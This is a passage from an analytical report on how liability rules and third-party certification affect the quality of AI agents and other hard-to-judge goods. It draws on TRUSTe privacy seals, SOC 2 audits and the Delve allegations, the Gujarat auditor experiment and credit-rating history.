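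This works only if victims get paid. If they can prove only 30% of the harm, a strictly liable vendor that does nothing pays $300,000 in damages. Testing would bring its total cost to $320,000, and testing with better data to $380,000, so it does nothing. In this example, strict liability leads to testing only if victims recover more than a third of their losses, and to better data only if they recover more than half. The negligence rule also fails at 30%. A vendor that skips testing would pay only $180,000 for the $600,000 of harm that testing would have prevented, which is less than the tests cost.

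Some vendors also have too little money to pay for the harm they cause. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause has little reason to worry about the part it could never pay, so it tends to take too little care. The start-up in the earlier example has $10 million and would owe its customers $100 million after a faulty update. If the chance of this is 1% a year and $300,000 of testing would remove it, the tests prevent an average of $1 million in harm. But the start-up can lose only its $10 million, so the tests are worth just $100,000 to its owners. They would need more than $30 million at stake for the tests to pay off.

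Courts could in theory make up for undetected failures by awarding several times the loss for those that are detected. This does little against a vendor with few assets, because higher damages only exhaust them sooner. Governments could instead require vendors to hold enough insurance or capital, or make a richer company liable as well.

### Dividing liability among developer, vendor and deployer

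For many agents, the richer company is the developer of the underlying model. The developer controls the training, while the vendor adds tools and instructions and tests the finished agent. The deployer, such as an airline, supplies its own policies and decides when a human should check the agent's work. If only one of them is liable, the others have less reason to be careful.

The EU directive lets an injured person claim the full amount from any manufacturer responsible for the damage, and that manufacturer can then seek a share from the others. A vendor is liable for a defective model that it builds into its agent. The model's developer is liable too, unless it proves that the fault lay in the agent's design or in the vendor's instructions. A firm that integrates a small company's software can agree not to seek repayment from that company. A deployer that only uses an agent is not liable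 under the directive, but one that puts its own brand on the agent, such as a firm that renames a bought chatbot, may count as its manufacturer.

De Chiara and colleagues model how liability affects two of these parties, an AI developer and an expert who uses its system, such as a doctor. The expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one that benefits the expert but may harm a client by more than the expert gains. The AI system advises on the choice. Its advice is correct when it is reliable and no better than a coin toss when it hallucinates, so a system that is reliable 60% of the time gives correct advice 80% of the time. The expert can pay to check the advice, which catches some hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent.

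If the expert is liable, the expert checks the advice whenever checking is worthwhile, but the developer spends nothing on reliability because customers won't pay extra for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, though less than would be ideal. Experts may then check too little and take too many risks, since someone else pays for the harm. Sometimes they become too cautious instead, because a bad outcome still damages their reputation.

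Making the expert liable can be the better rule only when it leads to checking that is worth its cost. Developer liability is better once the technology is reliable enough, which in the paper's charted example means about 65% of the time before any extra investment. For low-risk work, developer liability is always better in the model, because experts behave the same way under both rules. A third rule, under which the developer pays only if the expert checked the advice, can lead to wasteful checking and requires courts to establish what the expert did.

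The model assumes a single developer, defendants who can always pay, and full compensation for every harmed client. The last assumption favours developer liability, because if only one harmed client in ten received compensation, the developer would have a tenth of the incentive to invest.

Two other results apply to a business that buys an agent and bears all the harm itself. With no liability rule, the outcome is the same as when the user is liable. The business has good reason to check the agent's work, but the developer has no reason to make improvements the business can't see. If everyone could see how reliable the system was, the developer would have a reason to make them, because it could charge for better quality. A trustworthy certificate might therefore partly substitute for a liability rule.

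### Would wider liability deter useful products?

The case for extending liability to more kinds of loss is strongest where vendors could prevent harm cheaply and buyers can neither observe the precautions nor negotiate over them. A small business, for example, can hardly demand better training data. Liability may also increase trust. EU lawmakers expect their rules to encourage the use of AI, and in the single-round market experiments with GPT-5.1, every AI buyer entered the market when sellers were liable.

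The objection to holding vendors liable is that they would raise prices, avoid risky uses or leave the market. They might also design their agents to ask for approval constantly, much as some doctors order extra tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the developer stops offering the system if the possible harm is large enough. This is a good outcome when the system does more harm than good, but vendors may also withdraw useful systems if much of the benefit goes to people who never pay them, or if courts make them pay for harm they did not cause, as could sometimes happen under the EU's presumptions.

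There is evidence that liability can deter innovation along a supply chain. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines what happened after American suppliers of the polymers in medical implants faced a sharply higher risk of lawsuits. Innovation in implants fell substantially, although innovation in polymers did not. A polymer maker could lose far more in court than it earned from selling a little material for implants. For a similar reason, a model developer might refuse to supply vendors whose agents handle medical records or large payments.

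## TRUSTe privacy seals on websites

Unlike a lawsuit, certification can in principle protect buyers who would never notice a loss. But when a researcher compared websites using an independent measure of quality, those with TRUSTe's privacy seal did worse than those without it.

### What sites had to do for the seal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and CommerceNet, an industry consortium, founded TRUSTe as a non-profit in 1997. Websites paid up to $7,999 a year to display its seal, often on registration and payment pages. A fact sheet from TRUSTe (2007) lists 2,598 participating sites in September 2006.

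To earn a TRUSTe seal, a site had to publish a privacy policy, disclose what information it collected and how it used that information, and take part in TRUSTe's complaints process. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) notes that TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. Some of TRUSTe's rules repeated existing duties, such as encrypting card numbers, and a certified site could still send its users hundreds of emails a week.

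TRUSTe called its process rigorous. In a reply to an early draft of Edelman's study, TRUSTe (2006) wrote that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified. Its chief executive later gave a similar figure in Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011) and said most of the applicants who did not earn the seal dropped out because they would not make the required changes.

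TRUSTe rarely withdrew a seal. In fiscal 2005 it received 2,613 complaints and removed one company from its program. It also ran 592 site scans, 294 of which ended in failure or probation. But half of the violations it listed concerned a faulty "click to verify" link on the seal, and only 12 involved undisclosed cookies.

Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008) describes how TRUSTe handled several scandals. Gratis Internet, which offered free iPods, sold data on 7.2 million people. TRUSTe investigated in 2004 and found no violation, then removed the company from its program in February 2005 without giving reasons. RealNetworks' music software secretly reported what people listened to, but TRUSTe declined to investigate in 1999 because its seal covered only data collected through the company's website.

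### How certified sites compared with others

Edelman studied about half a million of the most visited websites, as ranked by a large US internet provider. He checked which held a seal from TRUSTe or BBBOnline, a rival programme run by the Better Business Bureau, which handles complaints about American businesses.

Edelman measured trustworthiness with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each form and counted the messages that arrived. It also used virtual computers to install the programs it found and check them for spyware, and it looked for scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

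| Group | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnline seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnline seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Fifty of TRUSTe's members were untrustworthy. There would have been about 23 if members had been untrustworthy at the same rate as other sites. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

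Sites with sign-up forms or downloads can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests than simple pages can, and their owners may also be more likely to want a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only these sites. The difference was smaller but still statistically significant. His estimates imply that certified sites in this group were about one and a half times as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones.

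The BBBOnline result is less certain than the table suggests. At the average rate, 287 sites would include about seven untrustworthy ones, and the difference between seven and the three found is not statistically significant, so it could be luck. Edelman writes that BBBOnline's advantage also holds among the more complex sites, but the estimate in his table is in the opposite direction and is also not statistically significant.

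BBBOnline checked applicants more carefully, requiring them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. But applications piled up. BBBOnline had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

### Why untrustworthy sites wanted the seal

Edelman's 2006 draft of the paper includes a simple model of which sites buy a seal. A site gains if

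visitors × share who believe the seal × increase in their chance of buying × profit per sale > cost of the seal.

Suppose three online shops each have 200,000 visitors a year, and 30% of visitors believe the seal. The seal raises these visitors' chance of buying by 1 percentage point at the two unknown shops. The increase is only 0.1 points at the third shop, which is well known, because visitors already trust it. One of the unknown shops also earns $4 per sale by secretly selling its customers' data.

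| Shop | Extra sales from the seal | Profit per sale | Value of the seal per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, honest | 60 | $5 | $300 |
| Unknown, honest | 600 | $5 | $3,000 |
| Unknown, sells customers' data | 600 | $9 | $5,400 |

Both unknown shops buy the seal if it costs $2,000, but only the dishonest one buys it at $4,000. A higher fee alone can therefore make adverse selection worse.

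Dishonest sites will pay for a seal only if it already has a good reputation. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's reputation came from its first members, which were mostly trustworthy companies hoping to avoid government regulation. Less trustworthy sites could then benefit from it. Visitors were slow to notice, because someone who gets spam months after filling in a form can't easily trace it to a certified site. TRUSTe also had little short-term reason to reject sites, because it earned a fee only when it issued a seal.

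The history of TRUSTe's membership fits this account. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. The 2006 figure is below 5.4%, apparently because it covers all members, including less popular sites. But Edelman applied SiteAdvisor's recent ratings to each year's members. Some early members may have behaved differently at the time, and dishonest ones may have closed before SiteAdvisor could test them.

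### What the measure of trustworthiness could miss

SiteAdvisor mostly tested for spam and harmful software, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices. A site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests for sending endless emails without breaking TRUSTe's rules, if its policy openly allowed the emails. SiteAdvisor's tests could also miss a site that secretly sold its customers' purchase histories in violation of its own policy. Edelman argues that visitors treated the seal as a general sign of good business practice. That makes SiteAdvisor a reasonable test of whether the seal helped visitors, but a weaker test of whether TRUSTe enforced its rules.

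TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor sometimes rated sites too harshly, but this would explain the results only if SiteAdvisor was harsher on certified sites than on others. TRUSTe also said that FunWebProducts, one of the four bad members Edelman had named, was on its list by mistake and had never held a seal. Two of the others had left the programme by then. Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe below its reply, wrote that some companies were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out.

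The study also doesn't show whether certification improved the sites. Those that joined TRUSTe may have been even worse beforehand, and the programme may have made them somewhat better. That would be a benefit of the programme, but it would not help a visitor who used the seal to choose between two shops.

### The missing annual reviews

TRUSTe's website said that companies with its seal had to be reviewed again every year. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged in its *Complaint* that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also objected that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, had renewed seals for clients whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit.

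According to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), TRUSTe replied that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and involved clients with multi-year contracts. Most of these clients had two-year contracts, and TRUSTe had reviewed them every other year.

The FTC announced a settlement in November 2014 and finalized it in March 2015. TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 per missed review, and neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting how or how often it reviewed companies.

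Advocacy groups called the payment far too low to deter future violations. MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that the FTC called it "a significant portion" of what clients had paid for the missing reviews in its reply. By that description, TRUSTe kept some of the money it had earned for reviews it had not done. A certifier that expected such a penalty could profit from skipping reviews even if it was sure to be caught.

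Visitors could not tell when TRUSTe had skipped a review, and its clients had little reason to complain about not being reviewed. TRUSTe's certification was therefore a credence good too. Security audits have the same weakness.

### When few buyers understand the certificate

Many visitors to sites with the TRUSTe seal seem to have trusted it, though it gave them little information. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) considers a different problem, in which certificates are truthful but many buyers don't understand them. Its result comes from a mathematical model of two competing AI providers and uses no market data.

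Each provider first chooses whether to sell a basic system or a reliable one. The reliable system makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run and has a fixed development cost. Its provider can then pay for certification, and spending more increases the number of buyers who understand that the system is better. The other buyers consider only price, speed and personal preference.

The model's formulas imply that, before certification and development costs, a reliable system earns more than a basic one against a basic rival only if

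share of buyers who understand × value of avoided errors > extra running cost + cost to buyers of the slower speed.

The extra profit must then also cover certification and development.

Suppose avoiding errors is worth $20 a month to each buyer. The reliable system costs $3 more per buyer to run, and its slowness costs each buyer $2. It then pays off for the provider only if more than a quarter of buyers understand the difference. If only 20% do, the provider needs certification to make it pay off.

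Suppose the provider does best by spending $1.72 a month per buyer in the market on certification, which raises the share of buyers who understand to 61%. With one plausible set of values for the rest of the model, it would earn $6.01 per buyer after paying for certification, compared with $5 if it sold a basic system like its rival's. It would therefore build the reliable system only if development cost less than $1.01 per buyer. If development cost $4, both providers would sell basic systems, even though buyers and providers together would be $3.46 per buyer better off if one provider sold the reliable system. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

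Disclosure, minimum standards and liability affect different parts of this calculation:

- **Disclosure** helps if it makes certificates easier to understand or cheaper to obtain. It does little if most buyers still can't interpret them.
- **A minimum standard** bans the basic system, so buyers don't need to understand anything. But both providers then have to pay for development, and buyers lose the cheaper option. In the example, the standard produces a net gain of $7 per buyer. If avoided errors were worth only $10, it would produce a loss of $3.
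- **Liability** makes the basic system more expensive for its provider, whatever buyers understand. In the example, one provider would build the reliable system if the basic one led to at least $6.50 more in damages per buyer. If damages equal the loss, buyers would have to prove about a third of the $20 in harm.

The model does not account for buyers having less reason to pay for reliability when they expect compensation. It also assumes that certificates are always true, which matters for the paper's proposed safe harbour, which would reduce liability for certified providers.

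US children's privacy law already has a safe harbour, and TRUSTe ran one of the approved programmes. In 2017 TRUSTe settled allegations by New York's attorney general that its scans for tracking software had missed most or all of the children's pages on 32 customers' websites (Hunton, 2017). Stein (2017), in *NY AG Settles with TRUSTe Over its COPPA Safe-Harbor Program*, adds that TRUSTe had accepted clients' assurances without checking them and paid $100,000. A safe harbour can weaken liability without protecting buyers if the certifier doesn't check the companies it certifies.

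### What a stricter seal would have had to change

To keep out dishonest applicants, a stricter standard has to cost them more than it costs honest ones. Suppose the shop that sells its customers' data makes 5,000 sales a year without the seal. If the seal banned selling data, the shop would lose $20,000 a year and gain only $3,000 in honest profit, so it would not apply. The honest unknown shop would lose nothing under the ban because it doesn't sell data.

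If TRUSTe had refused just 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites it certified, the share of untrustworthy sites among its members would have fallen to 2.5%, the same as among other sites. SiteAdvisor's automated tests had already identified the untrustworthy sites. But TRUSTe's chief executive called reviewing applicants who never became paying customers "a cost sink". A nonrefundable application fee would have covered this cost.

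Withdrawing a seal deters little cheating unless the withdrawal is public. Suppose the dishonest shop pays $2,000 for the seal and secretly keeps selling data. If the certifier catches it before the seal brings in any sales and withdraws the seal privately, the shop loses only its fee. Cheating is then profitable unless the chance of getting caught is above 63%. If public withdrawal also cost the shop half of its ordinary sales for a year, a 12% chance would be enough to deter it. TRUSTe said its goal was fixing problems, not "kicking out websites", and it kept its reasons for terminating Gratis confidential.

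A certifier of AI purchasing agents could copy SiteAdvisor's method by placing test orders that the agent cannot distinguish from real ones. It would also have to certify what buyers care about. TRUSTe's successor, TrustArc, now sells a Responsible AI certification, which it promotes partly as a way to build responsible governance into software development, but a vendor with excellent governance could still sell an agent that overpays.

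## SOC 2 security reports and the Delve allegations

Businesses that buy software often ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on how the vendor protects its customers' data. Unlike TRUSTe, the accountant needs a licence and must follow professional standards, but the vendor still chooses and pays the accountant. In March 2026 an anonymous client accused Delve, a start-up that helps vendors obtain these reports, of mass-producing them, which Delve denies.

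### What the accountant examines

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, introduced System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports in 2011. A control is a procedure for preventing or catching a problem, such as closing an employee's accounts on the day they leave. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, lists five subjects that a SOC 2 report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the vendor decides whether to add the others.

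For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. To test the rule about closing accounts, the accountant might pick 25 employees who left during the period and check when each one lost access. If the vendor missed the deadline for 4% of leavers, a random sample of 25 would contain no late cases about 36% of the time.

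The vendor writes much of the report, including a description of its system, a list of its controls and a signed statement that the description is accurate. The accountant is supposed to write the tests, the results and the overall opinion. The vendor also decides which products the report covers, so a software company's report could cover its main product but leave out its new AI agent.

A clean opinion means that the accountant considers the description fair and the listed controls good enough to meet the chosen criteria. It doesn't guarantee that attackers can't get in or that the product works well. Suppose the vendor of the food manufacturer's purchasing agent has a clean Type II report on security. The manufacturer learns something about who can read its supplier contracts, but nothing about whether the agent overpays for boxes. A report on processing integrity would be more relevant,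 because it covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. But the vendor might list a control to ensure that every order reaches the supplier the agent picked, without listing one to check whether the agent picked well. AIUC-1, a newer standard, deals more directly with the behaviour of AI agents.

### How the report became a condition of sale

Before 2011, many companies judged outsourced services by a report called SAS 70, which accountants had designed for controls over financial reporting. Customers increasingly wanted to know about data security too, and SOC 2 gave accountants criteria for judging it. Customers can also rely on the same report instead of each inspecting the service separately.

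Many vendors' contracts with business partners now require a SOC 2 report, according to the Journal of Accountancy. This has created a market for software that speeds up the process. It can connect to a vendor's systems and collect evidence automatically, so staff don't have to submit dozens of screenshots. Dozens of firms sell such tools, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most of these firms are not accounting firms and cannot sign the auditor's opinion, so some refer customers to a network of accountants, often small firms.

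These referrals can make an accountant more dependent than the usual issuer-pays arrangement does. An accountant who gives one vendor a bad report might lose a $5,000 client. If a software firm sends the accountant 300 such clients a year, offending that firm could lose the accountant $1.5 million a year. One remedy is to have someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor, which researchers have tested with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India.

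### The leaked files

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build Delve, which sells this kind of software. The company soon reached a $300 million valuation and joined Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In late December 2025, a few hundred Delve clients received an anonymous email. It warned that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was publicly accessible, and alleged that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, told clients that the allegations were false and their reports valid, and blamed human error for the exposed spreadsheet. In March 2026 an anonymous client, writing as DeepDelver, analysed the leaked files in a long online post, *Delve*.

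The post counts 494 SOC 2 files, many of them drafts. One generic sentence about security software on employees' devices appears in 493 of them. The sentence comes from the system description, which should describe each vendor's own systems. DeepDelver says the reports were nearly identical apart from details such as a short company description, diagrams and a signature, though one shared sentence does not prove this.

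The test results are stronger evidence. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II files reported the same results and listed the same four controls that the accountant could not test because nothing had happened to trigger them. For example, every file stated that no customer had left during the review period, so the accountant could not check whether the vendor deleted departing customers' data. If each vendor independently had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance of all 259 doing so would be about one in 590,000. All 259 files were also missing the same word in the sentence about security incidents.

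Some drafts contained the test results and the accountant's opinion before the client had described its business or signed anything. Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number under the opinion.

Somebody therefore very likely wrote the results in advance. The drafts alone can't show whether an accountant later did the tests and corrected the text. DeepDelver claims that the final reports matched the drafts except for a digital signature, and gives two companies as examples. If the same was true of hundreds of vendors, it would be hard to believe that accountants had tested each one.

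Buyers also need to check a report's scope. DeepDelver writes that in one file, the vendor's description claimed that the examination covered all five subjects, but the tests covered only security. A buyer would have to compare two parts of a long report to notice.

### One client's experience

DeepDelver also describes being Delve's client. Delve cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 when the client threatened to go elsewhere. For that price, Delve also offered certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system. The client says it got an automated scan instead of the penetration test. It also says Delve's software supplied minutes of board meetings that never happened and published a page of impressive security measures before the client had done any work.

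When DeepDelver contacted a director of an audit firm that Delve used, the director offered to arrange both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for less than $2,000 in total. At $50 an hour, that would pay for less than 40 hours of work on two separate examinations, so the firm could hardly do much testing.

The client was partly at fault. It adopted policies it knew were untrue because it had no time to rewrite them, and used them to answer customers' security questions. Quite a few of its customers never looked at the report. Others asked for the evidence behind it, and the client lost several deals when their security reviews stalled.

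A few careful buyers can be enough to make a cheap report a bad investment. Suppose a thorough examination would cost a vendor $14,000 more, and the vendor has 20 potential sales a year, each worth $10,000 in profit. The cheap report is more expensive overall if it loses the vendor more than 7% of those sales. But vendors have this reason to pay for real testing only if buyers can tell a weak report from a good one.

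### Delve's answers

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejected the accusations soon after the post appeared. It did not dispute that Delve used templates and draft reports, but it described their purpose very differently.

| Allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' results and opinions. | Delve provides a draft for customers to edit. Independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. |
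| Delve copied the reports from its own template. | Auditors provide the templates. Many clients adopt the same standard controls, so similar wording is normal. |
| Delve supplied fake board minutes and other evidence. | These were starting points, and customers were responsible for correcting them. |
| The "US-based" auditors were Indian firms that approved everything. | Customers could pick their own auditor or an established, accredited firm from Delve's network. |

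Shared templates would explain why many reports list the same controls, and perhaps why they describe the same tests. They would not explain why every vendor got the same results, unless the results were placeholders that the auditors were supposed to replace. With its clients' permission, Delve could support its account by publishing final reports in which auditors had changed the results.

Delve then offered its clients a free new audit and penetration test, both by independent firms. In early April, Kaushik apologised in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* for the inconvenience to customers and wrote that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve had removed some firms from its auditor network and halted any automation that interacted with audit work. These steps suggest that Delve saw problems in how it handled audits, but they are not an admission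 of fraud.

The same statement attributed the leak to an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and copied its audit spreadsheet, although in December Kaushik had attributed it to human error. The statement therefore confirms that the spreadsheet was genuine. Even if the spreadsheet was stolen, it could still be accurate, and the theft would have little bearing on who wrote the test results.

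Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory around the same time. The Tech reports that Kocalar described this as "parting ways". Inc. reports that three clients, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced that they were moving to competitors. Accorp, the audit firm named on most of the leaked drafts, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the advisory firm Development Corporate.

### The lawsuit over LiteLLM

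The allegations reached a court because of a separate incident. LiteLLM, a widely used software library, had obtained SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification through Delve. On 27 March 2026 attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, was one of the companies affected.

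ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade website, reports that two people are suing Delve, Mercor and the maker of LiteLLM in a federal court in Texas on behalf of everyone affected. In their complaint of 5 April 2026, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports and that LiteLLM's certifications falsely reassured companies like Mercor. LiteLLM has since left Delve and said it would get certified again through a competitor.

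Even if the claimants prove that the certifications were worthless, they may struggle to show that the certifications led to the theft. They would presumably have to show that a proper audit would have stopped the attackers, or that Mercor would have avoided LiteLLM if LiteLLM had lacked the certifications. Mercor was not a Delve client. As of early December 2026, no court ruling on the allegations appears to have become public, nor does any criminal charge or regulatory action against Delve.

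### The accountants' diagnosis

Accountants were complaining about quick SOC 2 reports before the Delve post appeared. In the February Journal of Accountancy article, Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, warned that speed may reduce quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien, another member of the group, said of some firms, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same". The article adds that a rushed accountant may rely too heavily on asking the client questions and accepting the answers.

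The accountants quoted work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have a commercial reason to criticise them. The software firms reply that their tools make SOC 2 more efficient and accessible. Both sides can be right, since collecting evidence faster does no harm if the accountant still examines it. But a buyer who sees only the finished report can't easily tell whether the software saved the accountant time on paperwork or on testing.

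The article recommends that vendors check an audit firm's size, qualifications, references and peer reviews before hiring it. This is sensible advice for a vendor that wants to find its own weaknesses, but one that only wants the report could use the same checks to find the least demanding firm, much as dishonest websites were drawn to TRUSTe's seal.

### How accountants check each other

The profession's main check on audit firms is peer review. Roughly every three years, accountants from another firm examine the audit firm's quality procedures and a sample of its completed work, then give the firm a pass, a pass with deficiencies or a fail. The audit firm normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so peer review has some of the same weakness as the audits it is meant to check.

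The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance that the AICPA issued in May 2026. Peer reviewers should ask how the firm under review uses outside software, whether it finishes its SOC 2 examinations implausibly quickly, and whether it adapts them to each client. If something looks wrong, reviewers may select several SOC 2 engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports.

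Reviewers often can't detect copied work from a single file because it can look reasonable on its own. A reviewer who reads that a vendor lost no customers in three months has no reason to object, but the same sentence in five reports, with the same missing word, is much harder to explain. If the reviewer finds identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests that ignore each client's own risks, the work counts as "nonconforming", meaning it did not follow professional standards in all important respects. The firm may then have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its completed work.

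From 1 June, AICPA staff also planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work, contact the lead reviewers early and help them choose which engagements to examine. In some cases a specialist checks the reviewer's conclusions, under a programme that began in the mid-2010s. Journal of Accountancy calls this programme effective but does not report how many SOC 2 engagements were nonconforming or how often reviewers missed problems.

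Peer review is also slow. An audit firm that signs 2,000 reports a year would issue about 6,000 between reviews, so a sample of five files would cover less than 0.1% of its work. About two-thirds of those 6,000 would already be out of date when the reviewer arrived, because buyers usually want a report from the past year. And peer review covers only the accountants, not the software firms that prepare drafts for them.

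### Do certified vendors have fewer breaches?

Even careful audits would be of limited use to buyers if the audited controls didn't prevent breaches. Neither of the journal's articles compares breach rates for vendors with and without a SOC 2 report. LiteLLM is a single case, so we can't infer from it how often other certified vendors have breaches.

Comparing the recorded breach rates of certified and uncertified vendors could easily mislead. Certified vendors are probably larger on average and hold more data, which makes them more attractive to attackers. Good controls also help a vendor notice an attack. Suppose 5% of certified vendors have a breach each year and 80% of those vendors notice it, while 8% of uncertified vendors have one and only 40% of those notice. The recorded rates would be 4% and 3.2%, so certified vendors would look less safe even though they had fewer breaches. A more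 convincing study would follow similar vendors before and after certification and count breaches that outsiders discovered as well as those the vendors reported.

It would also have to separate thorough audits from superficial ones. If both kinds produce the same certificate, a weak average effect could mean either that the standard is useless or that many auditors don't apply it.

### Comparing reports that buyers see one at a time

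DeepDelver and several other clients were already suspicious of Delve because they had done so little work to become "compliant". But only the leak revealed that hundreds of files shared the same text. The AICPA's rules restrict SOC 2 reports to people who know enough about the system to understand them, and vendors commonly ask for a confidentiality agreement before sharing one. A food manufacturer that buys one AI agent will therefore usually see one report and have nothing to compare it with.

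A bank with several hundred software suppliers could compare all the reports it holds from the same audit firm. The AICPA could do this for smaller buyers by requiring audit firms to file every SOC 2 report with it confidentially, then using software to look for repeated test results. This would cost far less than repeating the audits.

Such a system would catch copying but not every kind of fake testing. An audit firm could use a language model to word 494 reports differently without checking any controls. Reviewers would also need to ask for the evidence behind some of the results, such as the names of the 25 former employees in the sample and the system records showing when each lost access.

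## Changing who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

Peer review happens after a vendor has chosen and paid its auditor, so the auditor still has a reason to please the vendor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which about half of the industrial plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. Auditors of those plants falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit about 80% less often, and the plants then polluted less.

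### When honesty pays for a certifier

A certifier that fails a client will probably lose that client's future business, and passing the client may earn it something extra, such as a consulting contract or a bribe. But if buyers find out that it passed a client it should have failed, they may stop trusting its certificates, in which case its other clients have no reason to stay. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz 2004) works out when the fear of losing its reputation is enough to keep a certifier honest.

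A simplified version shows the main forces. Suppose one client deserves to fail and offers an extra payment for a pass, and that the certifier would lose all its clients if buyers found out. Honesty then pays if

chance of exposure > (future profit per client + extra payment) ÷ (number of clients × future profit per client).

With an extra payment of $40,000, the results are:

| Clients | Future profit per client | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
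|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50,000 | 18% |
| 200 | $50,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | $5,000 | 90% |
| 200 | $5,000 | 4.5% |

Large, well-paid certifiers have the most to lose from a scandal. Strausz's model similarly implies that certifiers who care little about the future stay honest only if they charge more than an ordinary monopolist would, and that price competition tends to leave a single certifier in the market.

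A certifier's size does less to deter leniency if large certifiers are lenient more often. A certifier that wrongly passes a tenth of its clients gains at least a tenth of its business that way. The chance of exposure must then be above 10% to deter it, however many clients it has. For a credence good, the chance could easily be lower.

A single certifier may also tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. Suppose the three purchasing agents from the lemons example, worth $100,000, $60,000 and $20,000 a year to a buyer, can be supplied at no further cost to their vendors. Buyers assume that any agent without a certificate is the $20,000 one.

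If the certifier publishes what each agent is worth, it can charge the two better vendors $40,000 each and earn $80,000. If it certifies only that an agent is worth at least $20,000, all three qualify, and buyers learn almost nothing from the certificate. Buyers then pay the average, $60,000, for a certified agent, so each vendor will pay up to $40,000 for a certificate, and the certifier earns $120,000.

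Lizzeri finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they know. But competition also reduces the profits that give a certifier a reason to stay honest.

### What happened to credit ratings

Moody's and S&P long dominated bond rating, and politicians and regulators repeatedly called for more competition. Fitch then grew into a serious rival. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as competition from Fitch increased, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately and matched bond yields less closely. The study was not an experiment, so something else may have contributed, but it gives little support to the idea that more competition makes the issuer-pays model work.

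The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. A fall in house prices that many people had failed to predict caused much of this, so the figure doesn't show how much of the error came from Moody's wanting to please issuers.

Better evidence about payment comes from a few years in the 1970s when Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did during those years, and that the gap disappeared after S&P began charging issuers in 1974, because S&P's ratings rose. Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent comparison by Strobl and Xia, in which an issuer-paid agency's ratings differed more from those of an investor-paid agency when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more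 business at stake.

In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect fees upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment after a bad rating, but the issuer can still hire a different agency to rate its next bond.

### How Gujarat's auditors worked before the experiment

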